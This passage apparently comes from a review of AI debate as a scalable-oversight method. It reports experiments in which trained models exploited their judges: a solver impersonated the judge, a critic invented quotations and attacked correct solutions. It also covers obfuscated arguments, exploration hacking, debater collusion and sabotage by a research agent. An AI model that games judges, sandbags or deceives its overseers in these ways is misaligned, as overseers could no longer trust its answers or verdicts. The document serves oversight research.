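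After training, the debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. When it debated itself on 433 new questions, the judge's accuracy was about four percentage points higher than with the starting version (p < 10⁻⁶). The truth advantage therefore rose by about 0.08, although the reward did not use the correct answers. Training consultants the same way raised the share of verdicts they won from 36% to about half but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

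Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with two stronger forms of consultancy, in which consultants argued for both answers without seeing each other's arguments.

| What the judge read | Accuracy, averaged over stages of training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the scores combined | 72% |
| Two consultants together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points of accuracy between consultancy and debate come from the judge hearing both sides, even when neither side answers the other. The other two points are more likely to come from training than from rebuttals. The debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not, and judges were as accurate when each debater had one turn as when each had two.

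The effects of training on debaters and consultants support this. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than its starting version. The trained consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though this drop was barely statistically significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first. The researchers then had GPT-4o, which they had not trained, judge the same models. The debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated almost perfectly (0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned to exploit peculiarities of the judge they trained with.

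One-sided training can have a similar effect with human judges. Arnesen and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback could make a model's answers more convincing but no more correct.

The four-point gain is evidence that the honest side can keep its advantage when debaters train to win, but the training was light. The debater was a much weaker model than the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, and knew more only because it could read the story. It was therefore unlikely to find subtle ways to mislead the judge. Because each debater had to defend an assigned answer, the experiment couldn't test whether training teaches a model to choose the true one.

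### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a Google DeepMind experiment from August 2026 in which the model chose its answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one model to play both a solver, which answers a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues that the answer is wrong. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model's verdicts supply the reward.

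The trained model was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers left unchanged. The judge could read the whole problem, so this was a visible-information setting. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them itself, and the solver began slightly below that level but soon passed it.

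For each solution, the critic wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then ruled eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, for example, the solver was rewarded 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver and critic could both reason privately at any length. The researchers compared this with training the solver alone before the same judge, and with training it on the correct answers, which gives a rough upper limit.

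After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whether or not it is true. On this view, it doesn't matter if the critic lies, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. This is a weaker goal than that of the original debate proposal, which was for both debaters to learn to be honest.

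#### Measuring damage to the judge

Most solutions were right, as in Elasky and colleagues' programming experiment, so plain accuracy would again flatter a judge who approves too readily. The researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, and FP is the number it approves. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

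In the example at the start of this section, 70 of every 100 solutions are right. The judge approves 63 of these and nine of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is

(63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28) = 0.61

Once the model learns to make wrong solutions look better, the judge approves 24 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only from 84% to 69%, while the coefficient falls from 0.61 to 0.14. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use a falling coefficient during training as their working definition of reward hacking.

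#### The gain from adding a critic

When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while the coefficient fell. Its accuracy on new problems rose at first, then declined. When it trained with a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
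| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Training on correct answers beat training with the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points, and adding the critic gained 2.11 of these points. The share of the gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 45%

This share is uncertain because both differences are small. It would be 23% if debate's accuracy were at the lower end of its interval and the other figures stayed the same. It would be 66% if instead only the accuracy from training on correct answers were at the lower end of its interval. Training on correct answers was also run only once, while training without a critic was run three times and training with a critic four times. The researchers acknowledge that they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

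The researchers consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall after its peak. On questions with unknown answers, developers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training there. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because half of the training went to the critic.

Without a critic, the solver also learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge or the critic, and it did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts in its reasoning.

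Learned tricks may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The model always earned more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller when the reward was based on the judge's verdict than when it was based on correct answers. This contrast was stronger when the team used only a fifth of the training problems. The researchers suggest that a model can exploit the same weakness in the judge on many problems, whereas a mathematical skill is useful on fewer. If so, a model could learn a trick on the few problems where it works best and then use it on many others.

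In another test, the team told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction both with and without a critic, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as it had without the instruction. Apparently, solving the problem correctly was still the easier way to win. The researchers consider this only a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a harmful tendency that a model has learned.

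### What the critic learned

The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, while the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues blame the judge's preference for longer text, and think that judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless developers restrict the players. Their favourable results therefore depend on the word limit they added after these runs failed.

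The limits prevented the collapse but not all of the exploitation. The critic often correctly pointed out steps the solver had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, but it also raised trivial ambiguities in the problems' wording and used emphatic language to pressure the judge. With a limit of 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy remained stable.

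Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Most of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered, but it learned the same behaviour with or without them. The reward made this likely, because the critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. In the original protocol, a debater could give the same answer as its opponent if it thought the opponent was right. Here the critic had no honest way to win against a correct solution, so even a fairly good judge would have given it some reason to mislead.

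The critic became more dishonest when the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and easily swayed the judge. The judge had the solution and could have detected an invented quotation by checking it.

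With the weakened judge, verdicts stayed accurate longest when the solver could reply to the critique, next longest with only a critique, and least long when the solver worked alone. Accuracy with the reply nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with only a critique. The reply gave no advantage with the ordinary judge, which fits the earlier experiments where extra rounds made little difference. The solver, too, learned to use emphatic formatting and accusations in its replies, but the judge's verdicts seemed to depend more on the mathematics.

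Another experiment tested whether the obstacle was the critic's knowledge or the judge's response. The researchers used the correct answers to train the critic and left the solver unchanged. In one version, they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether by defending a right solution or attacking a wrong one. The critic learned this slowly, even though the first version had shown that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

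The team suggests that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended not to change its verdict. The instructions may also have made the judge's task harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning can still produce a correct answer. Even after the critic found a real error, the judge might therefore have had to solve the problem itself, which debate should spare a weak judge from doing.

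It is also unclear how much the critic needs to train. The DeepMind team reports that preliminary runs with an unchanging critic did no better than runs without one, and concludes that the solver and critic must train together. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N results, in which an ordinary critic was enough, but neither result is conclusive.

### Higher accuracy with a worse judge

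In another experiment, adding a critic improved the solver but made the judge worse. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

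With the Llama judge, training with a critic raised the solver's accuracy more than training without one, but less than training on correct answers. But after about 50 training steps with the longer version of the debate, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it had found an error. It sometimes agreed with the solver at first, then reversed its position in its last statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

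The researchers repeated the experiment with the debaters' own model as the judge. The same problem appeared more slowly and was less severe. But at the start, this judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, and the solver improved by similar amounts with and without a critic.

The two projects differed in several ways that could explain the results.

| | Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
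|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or the debaters' own model |
| Problems | Similar to a difficult school competition | The harder questions in MATH, an older test |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Limit on private reasoning | None | 768 tokens |
| Last speaker in the longer debates | Solver | Critic |
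| Runs behind the main results | Three without a critic, four with one | One random seed |
| Effect of training on the judge | Verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with a critic | Judge increasingly rejected correct solutions |

The DeepMind team emphasises the difficulty of the problems, arguing that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting it to short reasoning. This could also have affected the critic, because when most solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real errors to find and more to gain from inventing them.

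The length of the critiques seems at least as plausible an explanation. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, well above DeepMind's limits, and DeepMind's critic dominated the debate when it had no limit. Wells and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. DeepMind's main experiment had both features too, so these alone can't explain the different outcomes. The projects differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

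A solver can improve even as its judge gets less accurate, because the solver learns from how much more reward it gets for a right solution than for a wrong one, which is *t* − *f* in the notation above. Suppose the judge at first approves 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so being right raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points. The critic later makes the judge so suspicious that it approves only 40% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are right, the judge's accuracy has fallen from 86% to 51%, but being right still raises the chance of approval by 35 points. The incentive disappears only if the judge rejects right and wrong solutions equally often, as it would if the critic always won. This probably happened in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

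Wells and colleagues note that developers who care only about the solver's answers might accept a protocol that makes the judge's verdicts unreliable. That would be risky on questions with unknown answers, because developers would see the judge rejecting most solutions and couldn't easily tell whether the solutions were bad or the critic was winning unfairly. The judge would also be useless for checking the solver's answers after training.

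The gain in accuracy also needs replication. The researchers show results from a single random seed, and they put more effort into improving the instructions for debate than those for the solver alone. They say the results don't support firm comparisons between methods. To improve the protocol, they suggest penalising a critic when the solver can show that its criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether such changes would make the protocol reliable or whether the critic would find subtler tricks, as the dishonest debaters did in OpenAI's physics debates.

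### Judge ability or the gap in ability

Stronger judges slowed the exploitation in both projects, but neither project shows how strong a judge needs to be. If only the judge's own ability matters, developers could build a good enough judge and keep using it. If the gap between judge and debater matters, they would have to improve the judge with every new generation of debaters.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training two small models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems, using 12 combinations of model and judge. The experiment had no critic, so it tests ordinary judge hacking rather than debate.

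One comparison suggests that a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the model being trained. A judge with 3 billion parameters was fooled about 3.5 times sooner in training than one with 7 billion, even though the 3-billion judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion judge had over the larger one. Across the 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training also approved fewer wrong answers later.

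This is weak evidence about debate. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged, which is the reverse of the situation debate is meant for. The one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as the model it judged and came from a different model family. Wang concedes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang reports checking the results, but an independent replication would be useful.

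The experiment is more informative about how unreliable a fixed judge can become when nobody argues against the solver. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially approved 80% of right answers. At that threshold, the most resistant judge approved 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and 47% in the later stages. For the larger model, the figure rose from 22% to 54%. Neither model's accuracy on new problems improved by more than four percentage points with any judge. When trained on correct answers instead, the larger model improved by about five points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain.

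## What the experiments can and cannot show about superhuman debaters

Debate would be most useful when people judge arguments between systems that reason better than any person, about questions that no person can answer. No experiment has combined these conditions. Researchers need known answers to score the verdicts, most of their debaters have argued no better than a human expert would, and many of their judges were weak only because they weren't given access to a text.

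### Limits that newer designs have removed

When Buhl and colleagues reviewed the evidence in May 2025, debate's gains in experiments that hid a text from the judge had not carried over to tests where the judge had nearly or exactly the same information as the debaters. Since then, two experiments have found gains without hiding a text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported gains on programming problems and puzzles that the judge could read in full, and Google DeepMind's training experiment found a gain in mathematics. But the judges in those experiments were language models. The closest tests with human judges are OpenAI's physics debates, which were unreliable, and New York University's code debates, which the team abandoned.

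Some judges know the answer before the debate starts, which can make a protocol look better than it is. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* controls for this by recording what each judge believed beforehand.

Debate experiments can only use questions with known answers, which may bias the results in debate's favour. People or a computer have already settled these questions. People may be better at judging arguments about them than about questions people haven't been able to answer, and no experiment can measure the difference without answers to those unsolved questions.

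AI debaters are getting stronger regardless of what experimenters do. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The student debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment are therefore no longer a good stand-in for the most persuasive debaters a judge might face.

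This result concerns one-sided persuasion, in which nobody equally skilled argues back, so we can't infer from it who would win a debate. Suppose a system can multiply a listener's odds on its side by 12 when that side is true and by 10 when it is false. If the listener starts at even odds and hears only the lie, they end up giving it a probability of 10/11, or 91%. If a copy of the system argues for the truth at the same time and the effects multiply, the odds in favour of the truth are 12 to 10, or 55%. If the system were twice as persuasive on both sides, the unopposed lie would get 95%, but the truth would still get 55% in the debate.

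The outcome of a debate depends on the ratio between the two effects, which one-sided experiments don't capture if they measure only how much people change their views. The effects also may not simply multiply. An opponent might expose a trick and cancel it completely, or a long and confusing speech might leave the judge unable to follow any reply. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive models made judges less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate, but their models were much weaker than current ones.

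### An attempt to extrapolate

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how well a weak overseer would do against a much stronger system. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini", in which the Guard tries to catch the Houdini and the Houdini tries to get away. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, based on the results of every pairing.

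They then compared these ratings with a rough measure of general ability, the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted lines that could go flat at the bottom, where a model is too weak to play, and at the top, where extra ability no longer helps.

The debates had three rounds, with 20 questions from each of four datasets. On one dataset, BoolQ, judges' and debaters' ratings both changed little with general ability. On the other three, more capable models were better judges, while debaters' ratings hardly changed. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that a judge specialised in oversight could remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

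The flat line for debaters is weaker evidence than it looks. The two debaters were apparently copies of one model, so any extra skill helped both the true and the false side. The researchers say they expected a flat line for this reason. The result doesn't show what would happen if the dishonest side found an argument that the honest side couldn't answer.

The extrapolation concerns a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so their probabilities multiply, and two steps that each succeed 72% of the time succeed together 52% of the time. For a system 400 Arena points above the first overseer, the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps is 51.7% in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games tested. The debate figure is close to no oversight at all, because a judge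 who flips a coin is right in half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

A gap of 400 points is also larger than any in the debate experiment, where the models' Arena scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, a span of 274 points. The estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue straight beyond that range. It would be too high if judges stopped improving or stronger debaters found new ways to mislead them, and too low if judges started improving faster.

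Data within the tested range are limited. With 20 questions, the accuracy measured for one pairing on one dataset has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Arena scores partly reflect people's preferences rather than a model's ability. The researchers told the models to deceive but didn't train them to. They also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

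### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A fit like this assumes that failure depends on skill, so a good enough judge would eventually be safe. But obfuscated arguments would defeat even a judge who never made a mistake. Barnes and Christiano describe them as arguments with a false conclusion and many steps, very few of them flawed, where both debaters know that something is wrong but neither knows where.

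They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers built by multiplying two large secret primes. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater applies a standard test that quickly detects such factors without finding them, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and makes two claims:

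1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*, apart from itself.

At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't say which without information about the secret primes. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater splits each range again. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof contains an error somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, each accused of containing an error that nobody has located. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof will be right, and so will almost every step in the false one.

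Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find the number's factors. They chose the example because it is simple, and they think their physics arguments are harder to tell apart from honest ones.

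They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". In formal logic, an implication with a false premise counts as true, so exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each assertion in two in the same way. After ten rounds there are 2^10 = 1,024 assertions, of which one is false, and a judge who checks one at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

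Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out honest arguments for two physics problems, and had around 30 claims for each before expanding half of the argument. Where the debaters disagreed most at the ends of the branches, one was practically certain and the other was 96% sure. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident, which is probably too much to ask. An expert may know the answer from long experience with similar problems but be unable to turn that experience into small steps a layperson can check.

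This undermines the hope behind the original complexity results, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, judges can trust only conclusions whose full argument a debater could write out and a checker could read. That class of problems, called MA, is probably far smaller than PSPACE.

Their evidence is informal. In a reply to a reader, they said they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and suggested that people may not be naturally good at this strategy even if it would suit AI systems. Later experiments on judges provide little evidence about the strategy. As Buhl and colleagues point out, most of them used QuALITY stories and short debates that didn't break a claim down through many levels, so debaters had little opportunity to hide an error in a huge argument.

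### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid the problem is to make a debater write out the complete argument, so that the opponent can search all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this isn't always possible, because the version a person can follow may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own calculation is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate short by giving the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true.

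1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims that would together establish it.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

During the debate, the rules also compare the probability Bob gave a claim with the probability implied by his later estimates for its parts. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction and loses if she predicted the wrong direction.

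A simplified version with one round shows why obfuscation no longer helps. Alice offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is zero. In earlier protocols, Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw. Here he only has to admit that he doesn't know where it is, and Alice can't gain on average unless she knows more than he does.

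But a dishonest Bob can use the same doubts against a true argument. If all ten claims are true and he gives each a 90% probability, Alice gains 0.1 by challenging any of them. If her argument has 100 essential steps, he can give each 99%, and she gains only 0.01. His small doubts can still add up to a rejection of her conclusion, because one false step would ruin the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability condition, which limits how much the conclusion can depend on small errors. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each smaller claim changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

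ρ × ε

Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of studies favour the drug, removing the majority requires overturning a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. Overturning a random quarter of the favourable studies changes each one with probability 1/4 and always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 essential steps, making one random step false changes each step with probability 1/100 and always invalidates the proof, so ρ is 100.

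An unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but shouldn't make it unsafe. Bob can still defeat false arguments, but Alice may also lose with a true one. She needs only one stable argument for her answer, which may be easier to find when many pieces of evidence support it than when it rests on a delicate proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for mathematical claims and this kind of debate for the rest.

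Stability also affects how many debates training requires. If debaters pick at random among ten claims at each of five levels, they need on the order of 10^5 = 100,000 debates to reach a single flaw. With ρ = 4, the new protocol needs on the order of 4^5, or about 1,000, to give a useful training signal. However, the theorem's upper limit on Bob's computation includes the factor 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each level. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. A trained Bob might need much less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

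The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody could run it, and ordinary training would have to find him another way. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem, which the current version, from July 2026, corrects.

*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes prover-estimator debate as empirically untested and calls for experiments with people, including some on whether small changes in judgements alter the outcome. Buhl and colleagues point out that, unlike cross-examination, the protocol doesn't catch a debater who uses a term in different senses in different claims, as dishonest debaters did with the word "iceberg" in the OpenAI debates.

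*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, proposes another protocol and proves it "instance optimal", which roughly means that no other protocol could do much better on any particular problem. A better protocol may still be possible if researchers can assume more about the structure of human judgements.

### Errors that an average can hide

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that people judge the final, simple claims correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a weaker assumption for conversations between one person and one model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Anyone who applies it has to supply upper limits on both rates.

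Experiments on judges supply averages, which can be very good while leaving a debater plenty to exploit. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of claims, independently of one another, and a debater can choose among 500 claims to argue about. The chance that the judge would get at least one of them wrong is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

If a judge errs on 1% of claims, a debater who can choose among ten claims has about a 10% chance of having at least one that the judge would get wrong. To keep that chance below 5% with 500 claims, the judge could err on no more than about one claim in 10,000. An experimenter would need roughly 30,000 correct verdicts in a row to be 95% confident of an error rate that low. Khan and colleagues' main test with human judges had 953 verdicts, and 12% of those after debates were wrong.

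To exploit a judge's error, the dishonest debater has to recognise it and steer the argument towards it, and the opponent may steer away. But real errors are rarely independent. A judge who misunderstands one claim about probability will probably misunderstand others, so a debater who learns one type of mistake can use it again and again.

Irving separates two conditions for debate and related methods to be safe. First, a hypothetical full evaluation, in which people judge the end of every possible branch of the argument, has to give safe answers even after small changes. Second, training has to reproduce one of those answers without carrying out the full evaluation. Systematic human bias can make the first condition fail, and then even perfect training wouldn't help. Irving is particularly concerned about plans to use such methods for automated safety research, because people like to be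 optimistic about new safety schemes.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes a way for debate to tolerate some systematic errors in human answers. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace the human answers to some questions with any answers he likes, as long as those questions make up at most a share ε of a chosen distribution. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only when her statement has an argument that holds under every set of errors within that limit.

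If Alice's case rests on one human verdict, Bob can reverse that verdict and win, even if she is right. She can still win if her case rests on more verdicts than his limit lets him reverse. Like stability, this favours claims with several independent lines of support.

Bob's choice of questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Developers can ask Cliff about a sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would need to have planned for a great many questions, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

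Wei Dai replied to the post that the rule might give Bob too much power, because only a tiny share of all questions bear on any one dispute. If 500 questions out of 100,000 are relevant, they make up 0.5% of the total. With ε set at 1%, Bob could replace the answers to all of them, and Alice would lose whatever the truth was. Irving's reply dealt only with how to choose ε. Apart from paying for better human answers, he suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little. He conceded that this isn't ideal, since the limit would reflect how high ε can go before useful work stalls instead of how often people are wrong.

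### Juries and shared bias

Another approach is to reduce the errors by asking several people. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk by a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots and that juries are a partial remedy. If each of five jurors is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

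*p*^5 + 5*p*^4(1 − *p*) + 10*p*^3(1 − *p*)^2

If five jurors each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If a bias lowers each juror's chance to 40%, the majority is right 32% of the time. Larger juries widen the difference: with 25 jurors, the figures are 85% and 15%.

A jury can therefore raise average accuracy while doing worse than a single juror on the questions jurors usually get wrong. Suppose individual jurors are right 60% of the time on three quarters of questions and 40% of the time on the rest, an average of 55%. A majority vote of five would be right on 59% of all questions, but on the harder quarter accuracy would fall from 40% to 32%. A trained debater would look for those questions. Voudouris also argues that combining verdicts can amplify a bias the jurors share. This fits the experiments with human groups,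 where groups that leaned the wrong way before a debate were still mostly wrong afterwards.

How much the jurors' errors differ therefore matters most. Tired or hurried jurors are likely to make unrelated mistakes, which a vote can remove, but a manipulative argument may lead them all to make the same one. UK AISI wants researchers to test whether training signals would be more accurate if they pooled people's judgements, gave more weight to confident ones or let people discuss their views first. Discussion could spread a correct observation, but it could also spread a mistake and make the jurors' errors less independent.

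### The assumptions behind a safety case

Buhl and colleagues bring these problems together in a sketch of how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. They imagine an AI agent that does AI research in an isolated datacentre. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. They mainly consider the danger that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance with false results.

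The developer would have to show that training had taught the debaters to play close to their best, that the best play is mostly honest, that the system stays honest during use, and that the few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. The experiments test some of the assumptions behind these claims much more thoroughly than others.

| Assumption | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|
| Debaters don't hold back strategies that would earn them more reward | Almost none. DeepMind's solver abandoned an instruction to give wrong answers, which is a mild test |
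| Obfuscated arguments don't win | OpenAI's debates produced such arguments, and the proposed remedy is untested |
| Small errors in the smaller claims don't change the conclusion | None |
| People judge the final claims well enough | Most experiments bear on this, but they measure average accuracy on questions chosen by researchers |
| A model can imitate the human judges without adding systematic errors | Limited. GPT-4o with participants' personas agreed with their verdicts only slightly more often than chance |
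| Step-by-step argument can establish the truths that matter | Indirect. Most tasks had answers that a text, a calculation or a test could settle |
| Continued training keeps the system honest during use | None |
| A few errors can't cause serious harm | None. This depends on where and how the company uses the system |

The first assumption concerns exploration hacking. A system might avoid a good counterargument throughout training so that training never reinforces it. Ordinary debate results wouldn't reveal this, because a model that holds back can look like one that has reached its limit. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. One test they suggest is to train Bob further while leaving Alice unchanged. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they would take that as evidence that Alice hadn't been holding back.

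They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument. Researchers could run trial debates in fields such as mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers, but the results might not carry over to questions without known answers. Nobody knows how low the rate of systematic error has to be. A further problem in AI research is that some sound judgements come from experience with many examples, and a debater may be unable to defend them step by step.

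The last assumption can make up for some weakness in the others, but only if the error rate is already low. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before each reset, needs ten bad ones to sabotage the research, and makes errors independently. The chance of ten or more errors is roughly one in ten million if it errs on 0.1% of actions, but 54% if it errs on 1%. A hostile system's errors wouldn't be independent, so Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if such a system had chosen it.

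The error rate in this calculation is the trained agent's. The judge's average accuracy doesn't determine it, because the agent may learn to lie only where lying is rewarded. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety argument of this kind with current techniques.
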